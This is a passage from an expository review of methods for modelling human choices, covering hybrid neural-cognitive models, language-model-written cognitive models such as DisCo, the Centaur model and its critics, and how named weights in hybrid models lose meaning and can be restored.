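
Another way to locate a gap is to replace one part of an explicit model with a network and see whether the predictions improve. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) did this for a game in which people learn from experience which option is best. On each turn, participants chose one of four options and won between 1 and 100 points. The points each option gave drifted over time, so participants had to keep learning. The data contain 617,871 choices from 862 participants.

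The standard explanation is that people keep a running estimate of each option's value and adjust it after each reward:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward - old Q)

Here Q is the expected reward and α is the learning rate. If someone expects 50 points, wins 70 and has an α of 0.3, their new estimate is 56. Eckstein and colleagues compared many versions of this model. The best had six parameters and added two mechanisms. The values of unchosen options fade back to a starting level, and a separate term makes the person more or less likely to repeat their last choice, regardless of the reward.

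They then kept this structure but let neural networks learn the update rules. One network received the latest reward and the option's current value, and the other received only the latest choice. This single hybrid covers every rule that uses the same information, including nonlinear ones that psychologists might otherwise have to test one at a time. Finally, they trained a recurrent network that had none of this structure and carried its own memory from one turn to the next.

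The researchers tested all three on participants whose choices they had not used for training, and calculated accuracy from the negative log-likelihood. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best explicit model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with networks as update rules | 60.8% |
| Recurrent network with no fixed structure | 68.3% |

If we treat the recurrent network as the best achievable model and use accuracy in place of error, the explicit model is about 82% complete. Replacing its equations improved it by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The rule the network learned for updating values was nearly linear, much like the original. The equations were therefore fine, and the problem had to be in the structure around them.

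Eckstein and colleagues also loosened the structure and found that successful models need separate, flexible memories that record much more about the past. A single running value loses this information. Suppose α is 0.5 and two people both expect 50 points from an option. One wins 50 twice. The other wins 30, which lowers their estimate to 40, and then 60, which raises it back to 50. The standard model treats them identically, although one has seen steady rewards and the other has seen variable ones.

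This result affects how we should interpret the standard model's parameters. A researcher could fit α to someone's choices and read it as how quickly that person learns, but α may partly reflect memories that the model leaves out. The term for repeating choices is also useful for inferring preferences, because someone who keeps pressing the same button out of habit hasn't shown that they value what it gives them.

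Replacing the update rule may matter more in other tasks. *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* covers people and other primates in a task where the best option changes. The most accurate hybrid updated values with a network that also received information about the context.

Once a network has learned a useful function, someone still has to work out what the function is. In an Oxford thesis, D'Ambrogio (2026) used symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that reproduces the network's output. Other researchers make the whole network easier to inspect. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used recurrent networks with very few units, so that a researcher can plot how the network's state changes after each reward. Kevin Miller and colleagues (2023) added bottlenecks that limit how much information each internal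 variable can carry, which makes the network more likely to store different information in different variables. With both of these designs, a person still has to decide what each variable means.

### Language models that write the theory

Language models can also write new explicit models directly, as short computer programs. DisCo, which Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) present in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, works like selective breeding:

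1. A language model receives a description of a psychological experiment and two programs that already predict it well, and writes new ones.
2. A checker called the Validator rejects programs that cheat, for example by using the choice they are supposed to predict or a reward that the person hasn't received yet.
3. DisCo fits each remaining program to the first half of each person's choices and scores it on the second half.
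4. The best programs become examples for the next round. From time to time, a component called the Cleaner has the language model remove parameters that duplicate one another or hardly differ between people.

The score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of prediction error. Lower scores are better. Kwon and colleagues ran DisCo five times per task, starting either from a standard psychological model or from a program that guesses at random. The table gives the average BIC on new participants.

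| Task | Participants | Standard model | DisCo, starting from guessing | DisCo, starting from the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 548 | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.3 |
| Learning which option is best | 386 | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Recognising words | 1,358 | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

DisCo improved on all three standard models. Starting from an established theory helped a lot with planning but made the results worse on the other two tasks, probably because the search stayed too close to the theory.

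The learning task, in which the best of three options changes every 15 turns and some people are slow to switch, shows how a new program can change the interpretation of the same behaviour. The standard model has one learning rate for pleasant surprises and another for unpleasant ones, so it explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes. The program that DisCo found has a single learning rate, and the values of unchosen options fade, so it explains the same differences by forgetting. Someone who trusted the standard model might conclude that a participant is unusually sensitive to losses when the participant has only forgotten about the other options. Kwon and colleagues point out that this can be tested, because if forgetting is the cause, people should be slower to return to an option the longer they have left it alone.

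DisCo studied planning with the two-step task, which also features in the Centaur research below. In a common version, a person chooses between two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The person then chooses between two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Suppose the rocket goes to its less usual planet and the person finds treasure there. Someone who just repeats what worked will take the same rocket again, while someone who plans will take the other one, because it usually goes to that planet. The standard model mixes the two strategies. DisCo's best extension of it added fading values and a tendency to switch rockets after a turn without a reward.

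The Validator was essential. When Kwon and colleagues started from the simpler of their two planning models and removed both the Validator and the Cleaner, 17.8% of the accepted programs gave different answers when run twice on the same data, and 2.5% used the choice they were predicting. The average BIC still fell from 221 to 158, which looks like a large improvement. GeCCo, an earlier system that also uses a language model to write psychological models, ended with a valid program in only three of five runs on each task.

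A program can pass these checks and still be a poor psychological model. The best planning program that DisCo found when starting from guessing stores two numbers for the second stage. One line uses them as the values of the two actions, and another as the values of the two planets. Each line is readable alone, but together they don't describe a coherent way of thinking. A psychologist could notice this by reading the code, which is an advantage over a neural network, but the score didn't reflect the problem.

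Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, used a language model's internal features to find new terms for the standard model of the two-step task. They grouped the features by what they respond to and labelled each group, for example as tracking outcomes. They then picked out the people whose choices the language model predicted better than the standard model did, and checked which groups of features were associated with this advantage. One AI agent used the results to propose new mechanisms, and another wrote them as code. The finished model added terms for missed responses, a changing balance between habit and planning, the influence of past choices, and switching between simple rules.

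Sun and colleagues measured fit by the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which also penalises extra parameters:

| Source of the model | 206 participants | 100 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 268.77 | 478.29 |
| Found by the same agents from behaviour alone | 268.73 | 473.53 |
| Found with the language model's internal features | 262.45 | 465.95 |

The internal features helped in both datasets, but the improvement over the standard model was only 2 to 3%. The comparison with behaviour alone is a good control because it used the same agents and search budget. The labels are only a source of ideas for new terms, and the evidence for each term has to come from human choices, because a feature that seems to track outcomes in a language model doesn't show that people track them in the same way.

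### Centaur

Centaur uses no explicit psychological model. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who published it in *Nature* in 2025, fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, on Psych-101. This dataset contains 160 psychological experiments written out in ordinary language, with 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Centaur predicts what a participant will do next from the experiment's instructions and everything that has happened to the participant so far.

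The fine-tuned Llama model predicted held-out participants' behavior better than psychological models designed for the particular experiments. It also predicted better when the researchers changed the story of the two-step task from rockets to magic carpets, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.51 per choice, compared with 0.61 for the psychological model and 0.63 for Llama without the extra training. These scores are equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 60%, 54% and 53%, respectively. Random guessing would give 50%.

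Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) reject this view in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They accuse its supporters of an "ascription fallacy", concluding that a system works like a person because it produces the same output. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so its doing so is unsurprising, and many different mechanisms could produce the same match.

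Centaur was scored on the two-step task to measure how closely its mechanism resembles a person's. It got 0.96 out of 1 for matching behaviour, 0.37 for generality and 0.17 for structure. Structure counts for half of the total score, which was 0.42. Centaur lost points on structure because it doesn't adjust a stored value after each reward, has no explicit procedure for planning, and can hold far more in memory than a person can.

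The ascription fallacy is a real danger, but the score is less convincing because it assumes we already know how people do the task. Among other things, it requires the model to update values step by step with the standard learning equation. Eckstein and colleagues found that models built around such values leave out much of what people remember, at least in their task. A network could therefore lose points for differing from an incomplete theory.

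Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that ordinary language models can match Centaur without being trained on human choices. They gave five models retrieved information about the two-step task, and the models had errors between 0.54 and 0.58, not much worse than Centaur's 0.51. But when the researchers removed the current turn's reward from the retrieved information, the error rose to 0.669 for one model and 0.688 for another, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing. Much of the original fit therefore seems to have come from information that a participant would not have had when choosing, which is the kind of leak that DisCo's Validator is meant to catch. They also advise caution in comparing their results with Centaur's, because they estimated probabilities by sampling repeated answers, whereas Centaur's come directly from the model.

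Da Pelo and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence on response times. People usually take longer over choices that are harder to predict, so Centaur's uncertainty about each choice can be used to predict how long people take. These predictions accounted for 87% of the variance in response times, compared with 77% for the psychological models. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that a model which predicts choices well will automatically be uncertain about the choices that are hard to predict, so this result adds nothing about how Centaur works. I still count it as a successful prediction of something Centaur wasn't trained on, but not as evidence that it deliberates as people do.

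Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. In several experiments, it kept most of its accuracy when researchers removed the task instructions or left only the person's past choices. It might be continuing patterns such as "left, left, right" without using any information about the task. Oh and Gobet tested this on smaller models trained on the same data by replacing the details of what participants saw and what happened to them with generic placeholders. Across 27 experiments, this eliminated 75.7% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. Shuffling the turns barely reduced accuracy when the turns were independent, but reduced it more when each turn depended on earlier responses. The models evidently use the content of the experiments, though this doesn't show that they use it as people do.

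### Predicting a choice and explaining it

A language model can also give a convincing-sounding reason for the choice it predicts. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates three achievements that people often confuse: predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it, and identifying what actually produced it. Suppose one program correctly predicts that a person will refuse a gamble, and another, told only of the refusal, writes that the person is afraid of losses. The reason is plausible, but neither program has tested whether the possible losses influenced the choice.

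Some language models write out their reasoning before predicting a choice, and training can reward them when the prediction is right. Wang considers this better evidence than a reason given after the prediction, but still not enough. The text may not reflect how the model reached its prediction, and even if it does, the person may have reached their choice differently.

Wang proposes that anyone who claims to explain a decision should say exactly what they are explaining, use a test that a system which only invents plausible reasons would fail, and limit the claim to the people and tasks they studied. To test whether fear of losses explains a choice, a researcher could describe the same payoffs as gains and see whether choices change as the explanation implies. To test a claim about attention, they could track where people look. This standard seems right for preference inference too. Before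 an assistant acts on "she avoids this because she dislikes risk", someone should check what she chooses when disliking risk and misunderstanding the odds would lead to different choices.

The same standard applies to explicit models. DisCo's forgetting term has a clear meaning in the code, but it is only a good hypothesis that fits the data until someone tests whether people return more slowly to options they have left alone for longer.

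### Smaller models as noise ceilings

Oh and Gobet suggest a more modest use for models like Centaur: estimating noise ceilings. They trained fourteen language models with between 135 million and 14 billion weights on Psych-101, and found that size hardly mattered for predicting new participants in familiar experiments. Training reduced the error of one model with 0.6 billion weights from 0.731 to 0.528, while a version with 14 billion weights reached 0.509. Their reproduction of Centaur had an error of 0.524. When they let the training adjust more of a model's behaviour, even the 0.6-billion-weight model matched the reproduction.

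Adding training data also helped less and less. For the largest model, successive doublings reduced the error by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Since neither size nor data makes much difference any more, the models may be close to the noise ceiling for these experiments. If so, a psychologist could run a small model on a single graphics processor to estimate how much room a theory has to improve. But Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the limit could come from the training method, which all fourteen models share.

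The results were very different on 18 experiments from outside the training collection. Errors for the eight models that Oh and Gobet could compare most fairly ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat a 14-billion-weight model with no training on human choices. A model that seems to have reached the ceiling in familiar experiments can therefore be far from it in a new one. To find out how much its own user model misses, a company would need to collect choices from its own app and train a network on them.

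## Whether the explicit part keeps its meaning

A company that finds such a gap could keep the network and train it together with the explicit model. The combined model would probably predict well, but its named parameters, like β in the Doritos example, could lose their meaning without any change in its predictions.

### How a weight loses its meaning

Suppose a model calculates the utility of a journey as

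U = a × x + g(x)

Here x is the cost, a is the named weight on cost, and g is a neural network that also receives the cost. For any number d,

(a + d) × x + [g(x) - d × x] = a × x + g(x)

If the named weight a changes by d and the network's output changes by -d × x, every utility and choice probability stays the same, so even unlimited data can't determine a.

Suppose a traveller's utility falls by 0.10 for each dollar and by 0.05 for each minute. They would pay 50 cents to save a minute, so their time is worth $30 an hour. The table shows what the named weights imply if the network absorbs some of the effect of cost:

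| Named weight on a dollar | Network's effect per dollar | Total | Value of time from the named weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.10 | 0 | -0.10 | $30 an hour |
| -0.04 | -0.06 | -0.10 | $75 an hour |
| -0.01 | -0.09 | -0.10 | $300 an hour |
| -0.20 | +0.10 | -0.10 | $15 an hour |

All four models make the same predictions, and the traveller's real sensitivity to cost is -0.10 in each. How a model splits that sensitivity between the named weight and the network doesn't reflect anything about the traveller, whereas liking and temptation in the crisps example both described something about the person.

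A planner could avoid the problem by ignoring the named weight and checking how the whole model's utility changes when the cost rises by a dollar. This works only if the network has learned a sensible relationship between cost and utility. In *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025), an ordinary network trained on travel choices in New York predicted about as well as a more structured model, yet its values of time were unreasonable.

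Hybrid models of the natural world have the same problem. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning*, discuss a formula for the carbon dioxide that an ecosystem releases:

release = base rate × Q^((T - T_ref)/10)

T is the temperature, T_ref is a reference temperature, and Q is the factor by which the release grows when the temperature rises by 10 degrees. If a network calculates the base rate and also receives the temperature, its output can include part of the effect that Q should measure. With a true Q of 1.5, the network could account for a factor of 1.2, leaving the explicit Q at 1.25. Someone reading Q would then think that 10 degrees of warming adds 25%, when it adds 50%. Taking logarithms turns this formula into the same sum as in the travel example.

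### What happens in fitted models

*Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning* (Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi, 2018), which introduced Learning-MNL, measured the damage in simulations with known true weights. In each of 100 runs, 1,000 simulated people chose between two options. Utility depended on three variables in a simple way and on the product of two others, which the modeller was assumed not to know about.

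| Model | New choices predicted correctly | Average error in the ratio of two named weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with the correct equation | 77% | 11% |
| Logit that leaves out the product | 66% | 16% |
| Hybrid whose network receives all the variables | 75% | 460% |
| Hybrid whose network receives only the other two | 76% | 11% |

The two hybrids predicted almost equally well, but only one had usable weights. The incomplete logit predicted much worse than the hybrid with shared inputs but recovered the ratio far better. Similarly, the plain Bradley-Terry model matched the voting-district rankings better than more accurate models did.

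*Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used foundation models for tables, which are networks pretrained on many artificial datasets that can make predictions about a new dataset from examples. A small correction network received only the foundation model's predicted choice probabilities. These probabilities reflect the cost, so the correction network could absorb its effect without receiving the cost directly.

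When Wang and colleagues trained the correction network and a logit model together, the cost weight shrank to between a third and a quarter of its usual size on two transport datasets. The value of time in the Swissmetro survey fell from 91.6 francs an hour to between 66 and 74. A smaller cost weight would by itself raise the value of time, so the network must have absorbed an even larger share of the weight on time. On a third dataset, about wearable devices, the cost weight roughly doubled. A modeller therefore can't correct the weights by hand on the assumption that absorption always changes them in the same direction.

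### Separate inputs

The hybrid in the last row of the simulation table avoids the problem because its network never receives the variables with named weights. But the network therefore can't make time or money matter more to some travellers than to others, as the suitcase example showed.

It can also fail when the two sets of variables are closely related. If the network receives the ticket class, for instance, it has a good deal of information about the price. Sifringer and colleagues tested this by correlating one of the network's inputs with a named variable. The estimates were practically as good as those from the correct equation up to a correlation of about 0.4, and they remained better than those from the incomplete logit models until the correlation reached about 0.8.

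### Moving the overlap back

Another remedy lets the network receive everything but assigns any overlap to the named part. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, does this after training:

1. Train the named weights and the network together, with no restrictions.
2. Find the straight-line effects of the named variables that best fit the network's output.
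3. Subtract these effects from the network and add them to the named weights.

In the second row of the travel table, the effect from step 2 is -0.06 per dollar. Step 3 adds this to the named weight, which goes from -0.04 back to -0.10. The total stays the same, so the correction doesn't change any prediction. Statisticians call this orthogonalisation, because what remains in the network has no straight-line relationship with the named variables.

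An older method applies the same correction throughout training. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) proves that this makes the named part identifiable. But networks usually train on small batches of examples. If a model has ten named variables and a batch has eight examples, straight-line effects can usually reproduce all eight network outputs exactly, so the correction removes the network's whole contribution. On a dataset of aircraft wing noise, Rügamer found an average squared error of 113 when correcting during training and 14 when correcting afterwards. The two methods performed almost equally on two of the other five datasets.

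In Rügamer's simulations, the typical error in the uncorrected weights was usually larger than the average weight. Both kinds of correction generally recovered the weights well. The network can absorb nearly all the straight-line effects in real data too, as it did in a biomechanical application in *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), where these effects became visible only after the correction. In Rügamer's analysis of American flight delays, the correction barely changed most effects, but scheduled departure and arrival times mattered more in the corrected model than in the uncorrected one.

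Orthogonalisation has a less obvious drawback. The *deepregression* paper (2021), which describes software for such models, explains that the network can still learn how variables act in combination. If luggage makes people care less about price, that effect stays in the network, and the named weight for price shows only its overall straight-line effect.

This overall effect also depends on which choices are in the data. Suppose each extra dollar bothers the traveller more than the last, so that their utility from a cost of x dollars is -0.10x - 0.004x². If their recorded journeys cost from $0 to $20, the best-fitting straight line through zero has a slope of -0.16. If the journeys cost up to $40, the slope is -0.22. With the same weight on time, the named weights imply a value of time of about $19 an hour in the first case and $14 in the second. The data now determine the cost weight, but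 it changes with the range of journeys recorded, even if the traveller's preferences stay the same.

### Penalties, priors and sign constraints

A modeller can also penalise the network so that it contributes only as much as the whole model needs to fit the data, as Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020) do in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*. In one example, they model a swinging pendulum that has friction with an equation that leaves friction out. Fitting the equation alone distorts the estimate of the pendulum's natural frequency, because that estimate has to compensate for the missing friction. When the penalised network is added, it can account for the friction, and the frequency estimate improves.

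Yin and colleagues prove that choosing the smallest network gives a unique split if the true law has a single closest match among the equations the physical part can represent. Holler and Morina (2024), in *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, prove a similar result for a large class of physical equations, given complete measurements without noise. In both cases, the penalty selects one answer from many that fit equally well. A psychologist would still need a reason to think the smallest network leaves the right amount in the explicit part.

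Cohrs and colleagues warn that penalties can bias the named parameters. Suppose expensive trains are less crowded, and a model leaves crowding to the network. If a penalty stops the network from learning how much people dislike crowds, the cost weight will partly reflect that dislike, and people will seem to mind high prices less than they do. A penalty can also reduce accuracy. In *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice*, a well-chosen penalty raised accuracy from 75.6% to 78.2%, but a strong penalty on the part that lets options influence one another lowered it to 69.4%.

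*Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System* (2023) describes a more selective penalty. It applies only to network output that the physical model could have produced itself, so the network can still correct everything else.

Cohrs and colleagues instead use double machine learning, a method from econometrics. They predict both the carbon dioxide release and the temperature from the other weather variables, then subtract each prediction from the measured value. They estimate Q from how strongly the remaining variation in release is related to the remaining variation in temperature. Errors in the two predictions have little effect on the result. On simulated data, the method recovered the true Q more reliably than joint training did, especially with few data or strong penalties. The method assumes that the researchers have recorded every important common cause of temperature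 and release, and that temperature acts only through Q during estimation. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar method for choice models but haven't developed one.

An informative prior adds outside knowledge, such as estimates from earlier studies that the cost weight is near -0.10. This keeps the weight at a sensible value, but if every split fits the new choices equally well, those choices can't correct a mistaken prior, and the estimate mostly reflects what the modeller already believed.

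Sign constraints are weaker still. They would exclude a traveller who enjoys paying more, but all four rows of the travel table would satisfy them. Wang and colleagues tested a logit that used the foundation model's predictions as an extra term and constrained the cost weight to be zero or negative. In 16 of 50 refits, the weight reached zero, which leaves the value of time undefined. On the wearables data, with one of the foundation models, the typical refit with a usable cost weight implied that people would pay $411 for a better security label, compared with $15 in the plain logit.

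### Fitting in stages

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues recommend fitting the plain logit first, freezing its weights and only then training the correction network. The named weights can't change in the second stage, so the value of time stays at exactly 91.6 francs an hour. On Swissmetro travellers left out of training, the two-stage method raised accuracy from 64.8% to about 71%, close to the accuracy of the foundation models alone. Joint training was at most 1.4 percentage points more accurate across the datasets.

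But freezing the weights also keeps any mistake in them. If the plain logit gives a value of time of 91.6 francs because it leaves out something important, the second stage can't correct that number. In Yin and colleagues' pendulum example, fitting the frictionless equation first would likewise lock in the distorted frequency. Staging guarantees that a parameter means what it meant in the simple model, but that helps only if the simple model was roughly right.

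### Adding other kinds of data

In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning for Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 30 people choose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In their model, people decide faster when two contracts differ more in utility, and look longer at the features that matter more to them. Jiang and colleagues report that models using both response time and attention duration matched people's preferences better than models using choices alone.

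However, response times can't solve the bookkeeping problem in the travel example. If they depend on the total utilities, they are the same in all four rows of the table. They can help when a model's terms describe mental processes that affect speed differently, such as habit and deliberation. Stated judgements are more direct evidence. Someone who says they would pay at most $5 to save ten minutes values their time at $30 an hour, and a modeller can require the named weights to match that value.

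Each new measure needs its own assumption about how it relates to preferences. A person may look at the price for a long time because it matters to them or because the contract is confusing, and their stated value of time may not match what they would pay to save time.

### Leakage through named concepts

Networks that use named concepts can have a related problem. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described concept bottleneck models, which score an input on concepts that people understand, then predict only from those scores. A travel model might score a journey's description for "comfortable" and "reliable", and use these scores to predict whether someone will book it. The prediction may depend on more than comfort and reliability, although a reader would naturally assume that it doesn't.

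But a score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than its name suggests. The network could give comfortable cheap trains a comfort score of 0.91 and comfortable expensive ones 0.94. Both scores correctly indicate a comfortable train, but the second stage can use the difference to tell cheap trains from expensive ones. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021 that learned concepts carry this kind of extra information, and that the obvious remedies don't fully prevent it.

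Leakage gives a named concept effects that belong to something else, whereas in the travel example a named weight loses some of its effect to the network. If a developer raised the comfort score to learn how much the person values comfort, the measured effect would include part of the effect of price. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 prevents most of this leakage, but it also discards real differences in comfort and can make the predictions worse.

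### Testing whether a parameter still has its meaning

The most direct test is to simulate people with known weights, as Sifringer and colleagues did. This can show that a method fails, but a success applies only to people who behave roughly like the simulated ones.

Refitting the model from different random starting points is an easier check. In Wang and colleagues' joint fits, which also resampled the training data, the cost weight shrank by a factor of between 1.8 and 10, depending on the run. Variation this large is a clear warning sign. Agreement between runs would be weaker evidence, because a training algorithm can favour some solutions for reasons unrelated to the science, as Cohrs and colleagues point out, so every run might settle on the same wrong split.

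Comparing studies is a harder test. Several hybrids have used the Swissmetro survey, and each predicted better than the plain logit in the same study:

| Study | Value of time in the plain logit (francs an hour) | In the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Sifringer and colleagues, Learning-MNL | 116 | 64 |
| Han and colleagues, TasteNet | 80 | 140 |
| Wang and colleagues, TasteNet | 92 | 74 |

(Sifringer and colleagues list 0.52 and 0.94 as values of time, but these are the cost weight divided by the time weight, or minutes per franc. The figures here come from their published weights.)

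The studies used different subsets of the answers. Han and colleagues report averages for time on the train, while Wang and colleagues report a median across people for TasteNet. Even so, it is worrying that better predictions came with a much lower value of time in two studies and a much higher one in the third. A planner who chose a hybrid for its accuracy could get either result from the same survey.

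A model's predictions under changed conditions can also expose a problem. Wang and colleagues simulated a 10% price increase for one option at a time. In 4 of 14 cases, a foundation model used alone predicted that the option would become more popular. For one wearable device, it predicted a gain of 4.4 percentage points in market share, while the plain logit predicted a loss of 4.8. The staged model always predicted a loss, but only because the researchers kept the foundation model's predictions fixed when the price changed. When they updated those predictions, the staged model's response on Swissmetro grew by 2.6 to 8.3 times, and its value of time typically shifted by 10% to 38%. Because the price increases were simulated, the test checks whether the forecasts make economic sense, not whether they are right.

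### Removing information from a model

Researchers often use ablation, which means removing part of a model's input, to test what the model relies on. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) tested whether one can conclude that people hardly cared about rewards if removing the rewards barely affects a model's predictions of their choices. The test used simulated people whose decision process was known.

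In the first task, they chose 200 times among four options whose rewards drifted. Their choices depended on learned values, on a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice, or on a mixture of the two. Xie trained GRU and Transformer networks from scratch and fine-tuned Llama, the language model Centaur was built from. For comparison, he fitted a simple learning model that updates each option's value after a reward.

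He then gave each trained model the person's real past choices but another person's rewards, and compared the change in its predictions with the change in the true process. Suppose this swap lowers the true probability of an option from 90% to 10%, while a model lowers it only to 80%. With two options, the model's response error is 0.70. The table gives the results for people who relied entirely on learned values, apart from some random choices:

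| Model | Prediction error | Response error |
|---|---|---|
| True process | 0.356 | 0 |
| Llama | 0.392 | 0.539 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.592 |
| Simple learning model | 0.556 | 0.407 |

The simple model made the worst predictions but responded most like the true process. Swapping the rewards raised the true process's prediction error by 2.07, but Llama's by only 0.19. Someone who studied Llama alone would have greatly underestimated how much these people relied on rewards.

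The networks could work without correct rewards because past choices contain much of the same information. If someone has picked the third option ten times in a row, that option has probably been giving high rewards. A version of Llama trained without any rewards had an error of 0.475, far below the 1.386 expected from guessing.

The ranking changed in a second task, where the simulated people searched a grid of 25 squares and nearby squares had similar rewards. When they relied on rewards as much as the task allowed, Llama had a lower prediction error than the simple model (1.946 against 2.182) and a lower response error (0.368 against 0.487). Better prediction therefore neither guarantees faithful responses nor always makes them less faithful.

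Xie fine-tuned Llama only once per condition, and the grid task had only 50 test participants for each mixture. The simple model may also have done well in the first task because it updates values the same way the simulated people do. The original reasoning still fails, because one clear counterexample shows that a small ablation effect can't by itself establish that people ignored something. For a developer, a better way to find out whether a user cares about price is to change the price the user sees.

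### Whether accuracy and interpretability must conflict

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, that people are too quick to assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She wrote that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared variables. A readable model also helps researchers find and fix mistakes in their data, which can make the final model more accurate. And if many models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them may be simple enough to read.

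The usual reply is that a constraint can't improve the best possible fit, and may exclude something people do. Research on choices offers some support for both sides. Readable rules predicted kidney-allocation decisions as well as a neural network did, but in the reward-learning game, a recurrent network predicted clearly better than the best explicit model. Rudin could answer that nobody has yet found the right readable model for that game. This is possible, but someone who needs a user model now has to choose among existing ones.

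Much of the conflict between accuracy and interpretability in hybrid models is avoidable. When the neural network has absorbed the linear effect of a named variable, orthogonalisation after training moves that effect back into the variable's explicit weight without changing any prediction. Accepting a misleading weight for the sake of accuracy is therefore poor design in these cases.

Modellers have to trade accuracy against interpretability when behaviour depends on more interactions between factors than anyone could read. They can leave the interactions out and predict less accurately, or put them in a network and accept that the explicit part describes only some of the person's behaviour. Sacrificing accuracy doesn't help distinguish two psychological causes that produce the same choices, as liking and temptation did for the crisps eater.

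## Whether people can read and correct the model

A weight that keeps its meaning helps users only if they can understand and correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a system that learns a person's preferences from choices, describes them in sentences such as "You aren't into action intensity", and lets the person edit the sentences. In experiments, people consistently liked the results of their edits, but the edits only sometimes improved predictions.

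### Turning choices into sentences

For films, the system starts with an encoder, a network that converts each film's description into 4,096 numbers. A Bradley-Terry model could give each number a weight, but nobody could read 4,096 weights, and a few dozen choices couldn't determine them. Wojtowicz and colleagues replace them with ten named dimensions, which they find in four steps:

1. A language model reads 100 pairs of films and lists five reasons why someone might pick each film.
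2. It groups the reasons into themes and condenses these into ten dimensions, such as humour, suspense and emotional depth, with a description of the low and high end of each.
3. It compares pairs of films on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the verdicts into a score for every film.
4. For each dimension, a regression finds the weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that best predicts the scores.

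The difference between two films then comes down to ten numbers, and the preference model needs only ten weights.

After each choice, the system shows one sentence for each of the three dimensions on which the two films differ most. The sentences use five levels of wording, from "prefer to skip" to "love". Someone who picks an action comedy over a quiet drama might read that they love action, like humour and aren't into emotional depth. If they picked it only for the jokes, they can correct the sentence about action.

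One version of the system lets people keep or remove each sentence, so they can cancel an inference but can't state the opposite. Another lets them pick any of the five levels. Suppose "love" counts as 2, "like" as 1 and "aren't into" as -1, and the system has generated two sentences that a person loves action and two that they like it. The average is 1.5. Removing both "love" sentences sets them to 0 and lowers the average to 0.5. Changing them to "aren't into" instead lowers the average to 0.

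The ten averages, written θ̄, serve as a prior for the ten weights θ. The system chooses the weights that minimise

negative log-likelihood of the choices + (λ/2) × |θ|² + (μ/2) × |θ - θ̄|²

The term with λ is ordinary regularisation, and μ sets how strongly the edits affect the weights. Before this step, the system rescales the averages to match the overall size of the weights it would infer from the choices alone. If someone's edits halved all ten averages, the rescaling would cancel the change. Users can therefore tell the system that action matters less to them than humour, but not that they feel less strongly about everything.

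### What the edits achieved

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the system on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers predicted each choice from the other 19. In the group that saw no sentences, a model with the ten named dimensions was more accurate than one with ten random directions in the encoder's numbers, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. The named dimensions also did at least as well as the ten directions along which the options varied most, so naming them does not seem to have reduced accuracy. These comparisons don't show how well a model with all 4,096 numbers would have done.

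The other groups edited sentences. The table compares a model that used their edits with one that used the same ten dimensions but only their choices. The last column is the average on a six-point scale, where positive numbers mean people preferred the summary of their tastes that used their edits.

| Task and type of edit | Accuracy gain, settings tuned afterwards | Accuracy gain, settings used live | Preference for edited summary |
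|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | 4.5 points | 1.8 points | 0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | 2.3 points | 1.1 points (not significant) | 0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | -0.7 points (not significant) | 0.1 points (not significant) | 1.07 |
| Films, five levels | 2.6 points | 0.5 points (not significant) | 1.37 |

The researchers tuned the settings on some participants and tested them on others, so the gains in the first column are fair estimates. But a company would need a pilot study to find good settings for its own product, and participants judged summaries produced with the live settings. For films, people clearly preferred summaries whose edits had barely improved the predictions, perhaps only because they recognised their own corrections. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that a summary is accurate.

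The edits helped less as the system saw more choices, so they are probably most useful for new users.

### Profiles and dashboards

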